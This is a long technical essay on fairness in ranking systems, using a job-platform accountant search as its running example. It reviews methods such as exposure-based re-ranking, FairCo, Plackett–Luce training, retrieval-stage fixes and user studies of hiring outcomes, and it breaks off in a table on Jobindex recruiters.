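The platform splits the matrix of probabilities into whole rankings, because drawing a name for each place separately could list the same person twice. It finds an order that uses only entries above zero, gives that order the smallest of those entries as its probability, subtracts that probability from each entry used, and repeats until nothing is left. Here the first round gives the order man, woman, man, woman, man, woman a probability of 50%, and the remaining 50% goes to the same pattern starting with a woman. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that such a split always exists. For N people it needs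 at most (N − 1)² + 1 orders, which is 26 for six people and 362 for 20.

The platform then draws one of these orders for each search. Singh and Joachims suggest tying the draw to the user's identity, so that someone who repeats a query sees the same list.

In this example, equal exposure lowers discounted cumulative gain by only 0.4%, from 3.8193 to 3.8031. (Singh and Joachims give the relevance scores as 0.80 to 0.75 in one place and 0.81 to 0.76 in another, and their printed results fit 0.82 to 0.77, but the percentage is the same for all three.) To make exposure proportional to relevance, the platform can use the same two orders and put a man first 57% of the time. Men then get an average exposure of 0.56 and women 0.54, and discounted cumulative gain falls slightly less.

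The loss of utility is small only because the scores are close. In Singh and Joachims' other example, where the women's scores are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same equal-exposure solution would reduce utility by 21%. Exposure in proportion to relevance is impossible in that example, because the women get 55% as much exposure as the men even if all three always come last, and proportionality would give them only about 2.5% as much. Singh and Joachims note that adding other people to the list can make proportional exposure possible.

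In the accountant search, the representation constraint requiring 40% women fails at rank 15 because the candidate set has only five women. The platform could still give those five 40% of the first page's exposure, since placing them at ranks 1 to 5 would give them 65%. But they would receive the share meant for all 40 eligible women, and the 35 whom first-stage retrieval missed would still get no exposure.

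### Keeping accounts from search to search

The linear programme treats each query separately and is fair on average over many draws. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, instead keep a running account for every person across different queries. In each search, a person earns a share of the total relevance and receives a share of the total attention. The series of rankings is fair if

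attention received so far ÷ relevance earned so far

is the same for everyone. Unfairness is the sum of the absolute differences between the two totals.

Suppose three accountants have 40%, 35% and 25% of the total relevance in every search, and recruiters look only at the first result. If the platform always gives first place to the accountant it owes the most exposure, each comes first once in the first three searches, in that order. After 20 searches, they have come first 8, 7 and 5 times, exactly in proportion to their relevance.

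This would often put a less relevant person first, so Biega and colleagues set a minimum ranking quality. For each new search, their method considers only orders whose nDCG, measured against the original ranking, stays above that minimum, and picks the one that most reduces unfairness. With a minimum of 0.8, the third accountant could never come first, because that ranking would score only 0.59. That person's shortfall in exposure would then grow indefinitely.

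Biega and colleagues tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using review ratings as relevance and repeating one ranking 20,000 times. When listings were simply sorted by rating, unfairness grew by the same amount with every search. With the method, when all the attention went to first place and there was no quality floor, unfairness fell almost to zero each time every listing had had a turn in first place. Boston has 3,944 listings, so one cycle there takes nearly 4,000 searches, which may be too slow to help a host who needs bookings this month.

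The paper reports the loss in ranking quality only as curves. The quality floor capped this loss, and in Boston the loss was often below the cap, partly because many listings had tied ratings and could swap places without lowering quality. The method did worse when relevance fell steeply down the ranking. In one artificial dataset with all attention on the first result, any floor of 0.5 or more prevented re-ordering. On the question-and-answer site StackExchange, people appeared in few rankings, so it took longer to balance their exposure.

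These accounts also omit any exposure owed to a woman whom retrieval leaves out of a search, because the platform credits her with no relevance in that search.

A successor, *Beyond Exposure* (2026), replaces exposure with income because a provider's earnings may not grow in proportion to time. Its method fills each ranking from the top, choosing each item based on its relevance and the current gaps in income.

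### Correcting exposure as clicks arrive

Both methods so far assume that relevance is already known. A news site has to learn during the day which articles its readers want, and the order in which it shows them affects what it learns. *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (Morik, Singh and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ten right-leaning and ten left-leaning articles, where 51% of readers want only the right-leaning ones and 49% want only the left-leaning ones. Sorting by average relevance puts all the right-leaning articles on top. Under the usual attention weights, they get about 65% of the exposure, although the share of readers who want them is only two percentage points larger.

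Their method, FairCo, works like a thermostat, which heats a room more the further the temperature is below its target. It sorts articles by

estimated relevance + λ × accumulated shortfall

To find a group's shortfall, FairCo divides each group's average exposure by its average relevance. It then subtracts the group's ratio from the best-treated group's ratio and adds up the difference over all searches so far. Morik and colleagues found that λ = 0.01 worked well throughout their experiments.

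In the news example, the left-leaning articles fall behind by 0.38 with each search. After six searches their shortfall is 2.29, which raises their score from 0.49 to 0.513, just above the right-leaning articles' 0.51. They take the top ten places in the seventh search, after which the two groups roughly alternate. The accumulated shortfall stays near 2, so the average per search is about 0.02 after 100 searches and continues to fall. Morik and colleagues prove that this average shrinks in proportion to one over the number of searches for any positive λ, provided that no group gets more than its due even when it comes last. A higher λ can make the order swing back and forth, and a lower one slows the correction.

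FairCo estimates relevance from clicks, using inverse propensity weighting to correct for position bias. In simulations with 30 articles and 3,000 readers, the corrected estimates approached the true values, while those of a system that only counted clicks remained off by about 0.25. When the day began with a long run of right-leaning readers, the click-counting system became more unfair, but FairCo did not. The simulated readers were unprejudiced, and the correction would not remove prejudice from real clicks.

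Morik and colleagues describe the loss in nDCG as small, both here and in a test with 100 films from five studios, but they report it only in graphs. An adapted version of the linear programme did no better and took much more computation.

They also tried making clicks, instead of exposure, proportional to relevance. This sometimes made exposure less fair, so a platform has to choose which of the two to equalise. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) questions whether matching platforms should make either one a business goal. It calls fairness "at best, a heuristic proxy" for keeping users, because popular and unpopular users may need different amounts of exposure to stay.

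### Teaching a model to vary its order

A platform can also train the ranking model itself to produce varied orders. Most such models use the Plackett–Luce distribution, which fills the list from the top by weighted lottery. Each person's chance of winning first place is

exp(own score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over everyone still in the draw

The winner leaves the draw, and the lottery repeats for the next place. The scale of the scores determines how random the order is. If the six job seekers have scores from 0.80 down to 0.75, the best has a 17% chance of coming first and the worst 16%, so the order is almost random. If the platform multiplies all scores by 100, the chances become 63% and 0.4%. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) uses a single setting of this kind to control how evenly a search step spreads exposure among the documents it fetches for a language model.

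*Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* trains the scoring model with fairness as part of the goal:

average usefulness − λ × average unfairness

During training, Fair-PG-Rank draws sample rankings, evaluates them on both counts and adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. It avoids the cases where the linear programme has no solution by using a looser, one-sided rule, which penalises a ranking only when the more deserving group gets more exposure per point of merit than the other group.

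Training can correct faulty relevance estimates, which re-ordering can't detect. In one experiment, relevance was the sum of two features, but the second was always recorded as zero for the minority group. A conventional model used both features and so underrated the minority. The linear programme then allocated exposure according to these faulty estimates, and the results became less fair as the experimenters put more weight on fairness. Fair-PG-Rank learned to give the second feature less weight. This addresses an upstream cause of the unfairness, a gap in the data about one group. But it worked because the training labels contained everyone's true relevance, and labels from prejudiced employers would not.

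The paper uses only curves to show how much fairness reduces accuracy. Without a fairness penalty, its neural network reached an nDCG of 0.771 over the first ten results on a Yahoo dataset, compared with 0.790 for an older method based on decision trees. A platform switching from the older method would therefore have lost some accuracy even without the penalty.

Newer work develops the same idea. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) trains a ranker to limit the difference in exposure within the first K results, where most searchers stop. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) has the ranker learn a distribution of exposure, so that engineers can express relevance, fairness or closeness to a chosen target as penalties on it. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (2026) studies rankers that lack group labels when they rank. Such a ranker could avoid some of the damage that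 wrong labels did to re-ranking at search time, but anyone checking its fairness by group would still need labels.

### When random order makes exposure less equal

Researchers often use a completely random order as the benchmark for equal exposure. A random order does equalise exposure within one list, but *Random Isn't Always Fair* (2022), by Bower, Lum and colleagues at Twitter, shows that it can make exposure less equal across a whole platform.

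Their example has ten users and ten producers, A to J. Retrieval gives each user four candidates, and each user looks only at the first result. The system's scores put a different producer first for each user, so under the fixed order every producer gets one impression. But J is in all ten candidate sets, usually in last place. A, B and C are in four sets each, and the other six producers are in three each. If the platform shuffles each set, every candidate has a one-in-four chance of coming first. J then gets 10 × ¼ = 2.5 impressions, and the six producers in three sets get 0.75 each.

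Bower and colleagues acknowledge that this example is contrived, but they report finding the effect in practice. One reason is that platforms fill short candidate sets with popular items, which get low scores because they don't suit the particular user. Sorting by score keeps these items low in the ranking, but shuffling moves them up, so they gain exposure across the many sets they appear in.

Their correction makes items that are in many candidate sets less likely to win the lottery. An item's weight in the draw becomes

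α × exp(β × relevance score) + 1 ÷ (W + α)

W is the number of candidate sets that contain the item. With a large α, the order follows the relevance scores. As α approaches zero, only the frequency matters and the weight becomes 1/W. Applying that extreme setting to the ten producers removes most of the inequality:

| Producers | Candidate sets | Impressions, fixed order | Impressions, random order | Impressions, weight 1/W |
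|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1.10 to 1.12 |
| D to I | 3 each | 1 each | 0.75 each | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| J | 10 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.01 |

Bower and colleagues also simulated 2,000 users and 1,000 items. Ten of the items entered candidate sets far more often than the rest despite low relevance. The researchers measured the share of all views that went to the top 1% of items, which would be 1% under perfect equality. Random order gave those items more than 20%. The ordinary Plackett–Luce lottery lowered the share to 6% at best, and the corrected lottery lowered it to 2%. In a second test, based on data on German loan applicants, none of the other methods got below 12%, while the correction got below 3% with no loss of quality. The researchers built the imbalance into both tests, so these figures show how bad the effect can become but not how common it is.

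The correction can also work for groups if W counts how often a group's members enter candidate sets. A job platform could use this to favour women because retrieval returns them less often. But the method only re-orders what retrieval returns, so a producer in a single candidate set can receive at most one impression, and a producer in no set receives none. Bower and colleagues concede that if candidate sets are unequal enough, no method can equalise exposure without changing the sets. The platform also has to estimate W from past searches, and the estimates may go out of date as items are added and removed.

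### When nobody is sure who is better

All these methods rely on a relevance score that may be wrong. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021), Singh, Kempe and Joachims regard this uncertainty as a main cause of unfairness and a reason to vary the order. Their principle is that if one person is at least as good as another with probability ρ, a fair ranking should treat that person at least as well with probability ρ.

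Thompson sampling is one way to satisfy the principle. For every search, the system randomly draws a value for each person's merit from its estimated probability distribution, then ranks people by those values. Suppose two accountants have estimated scores of 0.80 and 0.78. If each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the first accountant ranks higher in 61% of searches. If better data reduce the standard deviation to 0.01, the figure rises to 92%.

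On film ratings, full fairness in this sense lowered nDCG by less than one percentage point, and by at most 2% under more extreme conditions. Singh and colleagues note that the industry considers a 2% drop substantial. These figures are averages, and a shuffle can still seriously damage the results of individual searches. *A Theoretical Framework for Risk Analysis of Stochastic Rankers* (2026) develops estimates of that risk for each query.

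Singh and colleagues also tried the method on real users, with a system that recommended papers to people attending a computer science conference in 2020. They gave 213 users a ranking sorted by score and 248 a ranking produced by Thompson sampling. Sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure and lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.330 to 0.300. Users in both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations. Those with sampled rankings read 28% fewer abstracts but added more bookmarks, though neither difference was statistically significant. With so few users, the test could not rule out a moderate loss.

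Randomising is easier to defend for papers or products than for jobs. If a coin decides between two equally good candidates for one post, both had the same chance, but only one gets the job. Such luck evens out over many searches, but an employer filling one post runs only a few, and an auditor could hardly verify that the employer really tossed the coin. Singh and colleagues reply that strict sorting can be just as arbitrary. Choosing a graduate with an average grade of 3.91 over one with 3.90 is essentially random, though easier to defend.

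Uncertainty can also differ between groups. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The college has plenty of data on the 10,000 applicants in the majority group, and its model gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. It has so little data on the 2,000 in the minority group that the model gives each of them a 10% chance. These probabilities are accurate for each group as a whole, so about 200 of the minority applicants are qualified. But staff who read applications in order of probability will fill the class before they reach any minority applicants.

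Drawing lots according to the same probabilities helps only a little. Suppose the college draws "qualified" or "not qualified" for each applicant and reads the files of those drawn as "qualified". Staff would read about 1,190 files and find 82% of the qualified majority applicants but only 10% of the qualified minority ones, because the draw does not distinguish the qualified applicants among the 2,000 from the rest. Rules based on group size or exposure have a similar weakness, since they can place members of a group high on the list without placing its qualified members there.

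Rastogi and Joachims propose that, at every point down the list, the reader should have found the same fraction of each group's qualified people, according to the model's predictions. To find 500 qualified applicants this way, the college would read about 1,300 files (460 majority and 840 minority), compared with about 560 if it sorted by probability. The college's poor information would therefore create more reading for the college instead of reducing the chances of qualified minority applicants.

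Their rule applies to each single ranking, so it avoids the objection to lotteries in hiring. But it assumes that the probabilities are right on average for each group and that the people reading the files make no mistakes. Halving every minority applicant's probability would not change the ranking, because the rule compares fractions of each group's expected total. But if prejudice lowered the probabilities of only some minority applicants, those applicants would fall behind the rest of their group. Prejudiced readers could also still reject qualified people whose files they reached. Where the assumptions hold, reading the uncertain files produces the data the model lacked, so later rankings need less correction.

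## Acting before the ranking: data, queries and retrieval

First-stage retrieval left 35 eligible women out of the accountant search, and neither a minimum number of places nor a weighted lottery can bring them back. Including them requires changing the collection, the query or the retrieval step. Engineers can also correct the relevance scores, which leaves less for later re-ranking to fix.

### Adding to the collection

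*Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest widened the range of skin tones in its fashion and beauty results. The researchers point out that changes to retrieval and ranking cannot make up for images the collection lacks, so a site also has to find more varied content. A job platform could likewise advertise to women accountants, or make it easier to sign up after a career break. Employers and professional bodies also influence who signs up, and the accountants themselves decide whether to join.

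New profiles still have to get through retrieval. In the accountant search, retrieval passes on 5 of 40 women and 15 of 60 men, so an eligible man is twice as likely to get through. Suppose the platform recruits 20 more eligible women, which raises women's share of eligible people from 40% to 50%. If an eligible man is still twice as likely to get through, the 20-person candidate set will hold about 7 women and 13 men. Women's share of the candidate set rises from 25% to 33%, but the gap between the two shares grows from 15 to 17 percentage points. An auditor who tracked only the gap would conclude that the platform had got worse, although more women now reach the ranking stage.

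### Widening the query

The recruiter controls the query, but the platform can suggest changes. For example, it could show how many more people would match without a filter for unbroken employment, and leave the choice to the recruiter. A platform can also change the results without asking. Pinterest's engineers studied the words for skin tones that people added to their searches, and used these to help decide where to vary the results automatically.

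Search engines have long added words to queries automatically, a technique called query expansion. A common version assumes that the top results are relevant and takes new terms from them. If those results come mostly from one group, the new terms will probably favor that group too. In the thesis *Fair Group-Based Exposure of Documents in Ranked Search Results*, Jänich (2025), whose exposure predictor was published under the spelling Jaenich, tested a version that takes terms from each group's top results separately. For the query "disco music", it added "bronx" for North America and "reggae" for Latin America, but also "resignation" for Asia.

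On the 2021 Wikipedia task, with articles grouped by world region, this raised fairness (AWRF) from 0.480 to 0.507. Relevance (nDCG) fell from 0.278 to 0.249, a loss of 10%. Jänich still describes relevance as equivalent, because the statistical test treats differences of up to 0.1 as equivalent, and 0.1 is more than a third of the original score. The thesis uses the same test throughout, so its repeated finding that improving fairness does not reduce relevance is weaker than it sounds.

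A language model can supply words that appear in none of the top results. Jänich's method runs the original query, finds the three groups with the least exposure and prompts a language model for keywords that connect those groups with the query. It then adds the ten most frequent words and searches again. For "fishes", the three groups were Oceania, Antarctica and Africa, and the added words included "antarctic", "marine" and "freshwater". The table gives results for the 2022 Wikipedia task, with articles grouped by continent.

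| Method | Fairness (AWRF) | Relevance (nDCG) |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 0.503 | 0.523 |
| Keyword search with ordinary expansion | 0.503 | 0.523 |
| Keyword search with keywords from GPT-4 | 0.541 | 0.570 |
| Keyword search with keywords from Flan-T5, a smaller model | 0.535 | 0.469 |
| Keyword search, then re-ranking for relevance | 0.508 | 0.580 |

With GPT-4, the expanded query produced fairer results than re-ranking for relevance that were almost as relevant. With Flan-T5, its results were a tenth less relevant than those from plain keyword search. Both versions need a call to a language model and a second search for each query, and Jänich did not test whether the delay would be acceptable in a live system.

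The target in these experiments is also odd because it gives every continent an equal share of exposure, so a system scores better if it shows Antarctic fish as often as Asian ones. The method may not work for hiring. Jänich tried it only on geographic groups, because a language model can associate words with a place but can't identify, for example, which articles get few readers. A woman's accounting profile may contain no word that indicates her gender. Query expansion could still help if women tend to use different job titles for the same work, since the platform could add those titles to the query.

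### Reserving places in the candidate set

A platform can also guarantee each group some places among the items it retrieves. This needs simpler rules, because the methods that divide exposure in the final ranking are too slow for retrieval. Their computing time grows at least in proportion to the number of items. *FairSync* (2024), which aims to raise the exposure of the worst-off group over many searches, describes earlier methods as too slow for the same reason.

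Pinterest has more than 11 billion items, and Silva and colleagues describe three ways to include every group among the candidates retrieved from them. The simplest fetches extra candidates until every group has enough, then picks from each group in turn. The extra fetching slows the search, so engineers have to cap the number of candidates, and a rare group may still have too few.

The second method suits searches that compare items by meaning. Pinterest splits such a search across many machines and merges the best matches from each. Normally the merging step keeps only the closest matches overall. The modified system also keeps the closest matches from each group in a separate list. This takes little extra computation because the machines have already measured how close these items are, but the method cannot recover an item that no machine found.

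The third works on keyword searches and requires a minimum percentage of candidates to meet a condition, such as showing a particular range of skin tones. If too few qualify, it takes as many as it can find.

Silva and colleagues report that their changes to retrieval and ranking made results significantly more diverse in live tests, while measures of usefulness held steady or improved. Their main diversity measure counts the searches in which every skin-tone range appears at least once among the top results, so one range could always come last among those results without lowering the count.

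A reserved place also doesn't guarantee that the person in it suits the job. Wang and Joachims (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems*, therefore set a target for the number of relevant items from each group. Their method adds a group's items, highest-scoring first, until a cautious estimate of how many are relevant, based on past clicks, reaches the target. If the accountants' platform wants four women who suit the job well to reach the slower model, and half of the women the fast model ranks highest are that well suited, it must send eight women to the slower model, or twelve if the fast model is worse at judging women and only a third are.

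Wang and Joachims tested this with simulated clicks on 30,000 web queries, treating pages that had no recorded clicks as the disadvantaged group. Their two versions of the rule were the only methods that consistently found enough relevant pages from both groups, regardless of the amount of click data and the accuracy of the model. A simpler rule, which corrected clicks for position but left no margin for error, fell short more often for the disadvantaged pages. When the platform has poor data on a group, both versions select more candidates, which slows the second stage. Wang and Joachims see this as an advantage because it gives the platform a financial reason to collect better data.

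Their guarantee assumes that clicks reflect only relevance and position. If recruiters click on suitable women 20% less often than on equally suitable men, the estimated share of women who are suitable falls from 50% to 40%. The platform then has to pass ten women to the ranking stage, instead of eight, to reach its target of four suitable women. But if the platform also derives the target from those clicks, the target shrinks by the same 20% and the platform passes on only eight women, as it would without the bias.

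The platform's engineers control all of this, and they can reserve places even if they rent the retrieval model from another company and cannot retrain it. Bower and colleagues nevertheless defend correcting only the ranking. They argue that large platforms draw candidates from many separate sources, and that coordinating them could cause unacceptable delays or leave some users with too few candidates. They add that ranking has a more direct effect on what people see, because hundreds of candidates may compete for a handful of places.

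### Fetching more documents while ranking

Adaptive re-ranking retrieves more documents while it ranks. A fast search supplies the first candidates, and a slower model scores a batch of them. The system then uses similarities computed in advance to find the documents most like those it has just scored, and puts them on a waiting list. It alternates between the original candidates and the waiting list until it has scored a fixed number of documents. It can find documents that the first search missed, and the slower model doesn't have to score any more documents than before.

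On the Wikipedia tasks, Jänich found that this usually made results less fair. Similar articles tend to belong to the same group, so an unbalanced first batch brings in more articles from the groups it overrepresents. In the accountant search, the profiles most similar to those of 15 men would probably also belong mostly to men.

Jänich then tried six ways of balancing the process. Two change the map of similarities in advance, and four change which documents the system picks while it runs. The best overall takes the highest-scoring documents from every group in each batch and gives priority to those that were added to the waiting list early. The table compares its fairness scores with those of a method that fetches no new documents. This second method generates 20 likely queries for each document in the most neglected group and raises the document's score if one of them resembles the user's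 query more closely than the document does.

| Articles grouped by | Re-ranking for relevance | Adaptive re-ranking | Balanced adaptive re-ranking | Re-scoring with generated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letter of title | 0.776 | 0.736 | 0.798 | 0.822 |
| Age of article | 0.679 | 0.655 | 0.742 | 0.736 |
| Popularity | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.741 | 0.745 |
| Age of topic | 0.548 | 0.540 | 0.605 | 0.597 |
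| Number of languages | 0.684 | 0.663 | 0.729 | 0.754 |
| Continent | 0.508 | 0.487 | 0.488 | 0.529 |
| World region (2021 task) | 0.507 | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.509 |

Balancing made results fairer than ordinary re-ranking did for five of the seven groupings, made almost no difference for world regions and made results for continents less fair. Relevance stayed about the same or rose slightly. Jänich reports fairness gains of up to 13% over the unbalanced version, but the largest gain over ordinary re-ranking in the table is about 10%.

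The last column fits poorly with Jaenich and colleagues' earlier argument that adding a group's documents does more for its exposure than re-ordering them. Re-scoring the existing candidates did better than balanced fetching for four groupings and about as well for the other three, probably because the candidate set was very large. For the query "Catholicism", re-scoring lifted the article on the Catholic Church in Germany from 945th place to 33rd. A system that scores nearly a thousand candidates and shows a hundred has many more low-ranked documents to promote than one that passes on only 20 accountants. Jaenich did not compare either method with a fair re-ranking rule such as LinkedIn's, so it is unclear how much balanced fetching would add to such a rule.

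These methods need group labels too. Pinterest gets them from a computer vision model that detects skin tones. Where labels are missing, Jänich estimates a group's share of the results directly, correcting a classifier's errors with a sample of labelled documents that match the same query. For geographic groups, the average error in measured unfairness was 0.13 with this method, down from 0.21 when counting the classifier's labels. The method can show that a group is losing exposure, but it does not identify the documents to promote.

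### Eight women instead of five

Suppose the accountants' platform repairs its retrieval so that the 20 candidates include eight women. Women then make up 40% of both the candidate set and the eligible people, so there is no longer a dispute over which figure should be the reference share. The ranking can also meet a 40% minimum at every rank, whereas with five women it failed at rank 15.

Suppose also that the scoring model ranks the three new women last. The table shows the results without DetGreedy, the rule LinkedIn tested, and with it set to 40%.

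| Women among the 20 | Order | Women's ranks on first page | Women's share of first-page exposure | Women's share of exposure over both pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | By score | 7, 10 | 13.7% | 19% to 20% |
| 8 | By score | 7, 10 | 13.7% | 29% to 30% |
| 5 | DetGreedy | 3, 5, 8, 10 | 32.8% | 25% |
| 8 | DetGreedy | 3, 5, 8, 10 | 32.8% | 35% |

Repairing retrieval changes nothing for a recruiter who reads only the first page. Re-ranking alone gives the full improvement there, because the page needs four women and the old candidate set already had five. If the recruiter reads both pages, repairing retrieval helps more than re-ranking, and doing both helps most.

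Changing retrieval would matter more if the original candidate set had included only two women, because no re-ranking could then have put four on the first page. It would also matter more if the slower model gave the newly retrieved women high scores, since they could then reach the first page on those scores. Silva and colleagues changed both stages at Pinterest for similar reasons.

### Repairing the scores

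DetGreedy moves women up the page without changing the scores that ranked them low. If a repair gave men and women the same distribution of scores, eight women among 20 would receive 40% of the first page's exposure on average, and five would receive 25%, without any fairness rule.

A more accurate model is not enough to make a ranking fairer. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* compared six re-ranking models on the 2022 Wikipedia data. Relevance (nDCG) ranged from 0.25 to a perfect 1.00, but fairness (AWRF) stayed between 0.33 and 0.35. The models largely preserved the fairness of the rankings they started from.

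Engineers can instead repair the data from which the model learns. Morik and colleagues did this for clicks by correcting for position bias. Without such a correction, the errors can persist. *Mitigating Exposure Bias in Online Learning to Rank Recommendation* found that the algorithms it examined, which learn from clicks while running, failed to reduce exposure bias in the long run. Updating each item's estimated value based on both its position and the user's response made exposure fairer over time on two real datasets, while accuracy held steady.

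Correcting clicks for position does not remove the effect of recruiters' prejudice. In the earlier example, prejudice left the woman with 400 corrected clicks and an equally good man with 500. To find out whether her name was the reason, the platform could hide names and photographs in a random tenth of searches. If her corrected rate then matched his, the platform could retrain the model on those searches alone. That would discard nine tenths of the data, and recruiters could still mark her down for a career break visible in her profile. Employers could do more by having several people assess a sample of profiles against agreed criteria, though the assessors may be prejudiced too.

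Retraining with Wang and Joachims' method also requires every candidate to have some chance of being seen. Repairing retrieval creates that chance only if recruiters read far enough down the results. If they do, a woman at rank 20 whom half of them would choose gets about 114 clicks in 1,000 searches, enough to start correcting a score that was too low. If they stop after the first page, she gets no clicks, and the platform must sometimes show her higher up to learn whether her low score was right.

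## Whether a higher place leads to better outcomes

A re-ranking rule controls placement, the rank at which someone appears, and exposure metrics estimate attention from that rank. An accountant looking for a job also needs the recruiter to choose her (selection) and the job to leave her better off over time (lasting benefit). A platform can improve one of these without improving the next.

Suppose that recruiters contact half of the men whose profiles they look at but, through prejudice, only 40% of the equally good women. On the original accountant page, women get 13.7% of the exposure and 11% of the contacts. With a 40% target, DetGreedy, the rule LinkedIn tested, raises women's share of the exposure to 32.8% and their share of the contacts to 28%, even though the recruiters are as prejudiced as before. But a woman still needs 25% more exposure than an equally good man to get as many contacts.

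The calculation assumes that rank affects whether recruiters look, but not what they decide after looking. *The Power of Rankings* supports this assumption for hotels, using a field experiment in which the travel site Expedia varied the order of its results. Rank changed which hotels people looked at, but not whether they booked a hotel once they had looked at it. Recruiters may behave differently if they take a high rank as a sign of quality.

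### Choosing from ten TaskRabbit workers

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested how workers' places in a ranking affect whether employers choose them. They recruited 1,079 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Each participant played an employer on TaskRabbit, where people hire help for odd jobs, and picked four workers in order of preference for each of three jobs. The workers came from three lists, each with seven men and three women, which showed their real records of completed tasks, reviews and reliability under invented names.

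Each participant saw the lists in TaskRabbit's order, a random order or an order made by DetGreedy. The target for women was 42%, their share of workers on TaskRabbit. The table shows the percentage of women among the participants' first choices and among all four picks.

| Job | First choice: TaskRabbit's order | First choice: random | First choice: DetGreedy | All four: TaskRabbit's order | All four: random | All four: DetGreedy |
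|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Women made up 30% of every list. DetGreedy raised their share of participants' first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four picks by only about 2 to 5 points. It mostly moved women up the participants' order of preference.

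Random order produced much of the same gain, probably because it gave women nearly as much exposure. Under the usual attention weights, women got between 20% and 23% of the exposure in TaskRabbit's order and would get 30% on average in a random one. The DetGreedy lists put women at ranks 2, 4 and 6, which gives them 31%. The rule as LinkedIn's engineers described it would put women at ranks 3, 5 and 8, which gives them 26%, so a platform that followed it exactly might see smaller gains.

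Results also depended on how the women's records compared with the men's. These are simple averages over the three jobs:

| Women's records compared with the men's | Women among first choices, TaskRabbit's order → DetGreedy | Women among all four picks, TaskRabbit's order → DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|
| Far fewer completed tasks | 5% → 14% | 18% → 22% |
| As good or better | 36% → 56% | 46% → 47% |
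| Similar, with hardly any experience on either side | 5% → 14% | 18% → 24% |

Sühr and colleagues conclude that fair ranking works best when women's profiles resemble men's, and that it does little when employers already choose women at equal rates. The figures for all four picks fit this conclusion, but those for first choices do not, because the largest gain came on the list where the women had good records and TaskRabbit had ranked them low. The gain in first choices may matter more, since an employer with one vacancy acts on the first choice.

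They also conclude that fair ranking is less effective where employers have a persistent gender preference, as with moving jobs. Yet women gained most in moving jobs, where they had started lowest. The preference is clearer when the genders on the lists are swapped, so that each list has three men and seven women. When DetGreedy ordered the list with the weakest minority records, the three men received 23% of the picks for moving jobs, while three women with the same records in the same places received 18%. In event staffing and shopping, women in the minority did better overall than men in the minority.

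Some participants wrote that they had deliberately balanced men and women, or had favoured one gender for one job and made up for it in another. This is easy when filling three jobs within a few minutes, but an employer with a single post has no second job in which to compensate.

The participants had little at stake. They earned 70 cents and a 15-cent bonus, which they believed depended on a company hiring one of their picks, though no company hired anyone. The researchers also searched in different places until they found lists with three women, at most one of them in the top five, so the study shows what fair ranking can do for lists with room to improve, not for typical ones.

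All ten workers fitted on one screen, so participants could easily look at everyone. Part of the effect may therefore have come from trust in the ranking, since the instructions said that an algorithm had ranked the workers by criteria that included how likely they were to be hired and do the job well. Employers who knew that a platform had re-ordered its list for fairness might give the order less weight.

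### More women on the list

A minimum such as LinkedIn's can change how many women are on the first page as well as where they appear. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *What You See Is What You Get?*, tested the effect of the number of women alone. More than 4,900 people each saw eight invented profiles for one of 14 professions and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. Each list contained two, four or six women. The researchers assigned genders to profiles at random and shuffled the order, so neither qualifications nor rank could explain a preference for one gender.

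When women made up half the profiles, participants showed no detectable gender bias in ten of the 14 professions. Women received 53% of the picks for software engineers and 50% for plumbers, although 3.5% of real plumbers were women. If recruiters chose accountants the same way, showing four women on a page instead of two would double women's share of the picks.

Preferences persisted in other professions. Participants gave women 60% of their picks for obstetrician-gynaecologists and 58% for nannies, and still preferred women when the researchers changed the number of women on the list. They had smaller preferences against women as dermatologists (45%) and urologists (47%). Male and female participants sometimes had opposite preferences, which cancelled each other out in the total.

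Peng and colleagues found no significant bias in the first choice alone and suggest that people judge more objectively when they pick only one person. But the sample may have been too small to detect such a bias. Only 100 people judged each balanced list, and women made up 59% of first-choice gynaecologists, almost the same as their 60% share of all four picks. The experiment also kept education and experience equal, so it cannot show how employers treat a woman whose profile is weaker because of a career break.

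### Recruiters with an AI system's advice

A recommendation can steer people towards unfair choices as well as fair ones. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people pick job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates with no AI advice or neutral advice, but when the advice was severely biased, they picked the candidates it favoured about 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues also report that, in some circumstances, biased advice swayed even people who thought it poor or unimportant.

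Professional recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, seem to have resisted more. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies that these recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates. Recruiters could check or skip this list before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs by hand.

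The table gives an available woman's chance of reaching each stage, divided by an available man's. A value of 1 means equal chances.

| Stage | AI system alone | Recruiter skipped the list | Recruiter checked the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the 100 recommended | 0.64 | | 0.66 |
| At the top of the recommendations | 0.70 | | 0.71 |
| Viewed in search results | | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Profile opened | | 0.69 | 0.78 |
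| Contacted | | 0.81 | 0.85 |

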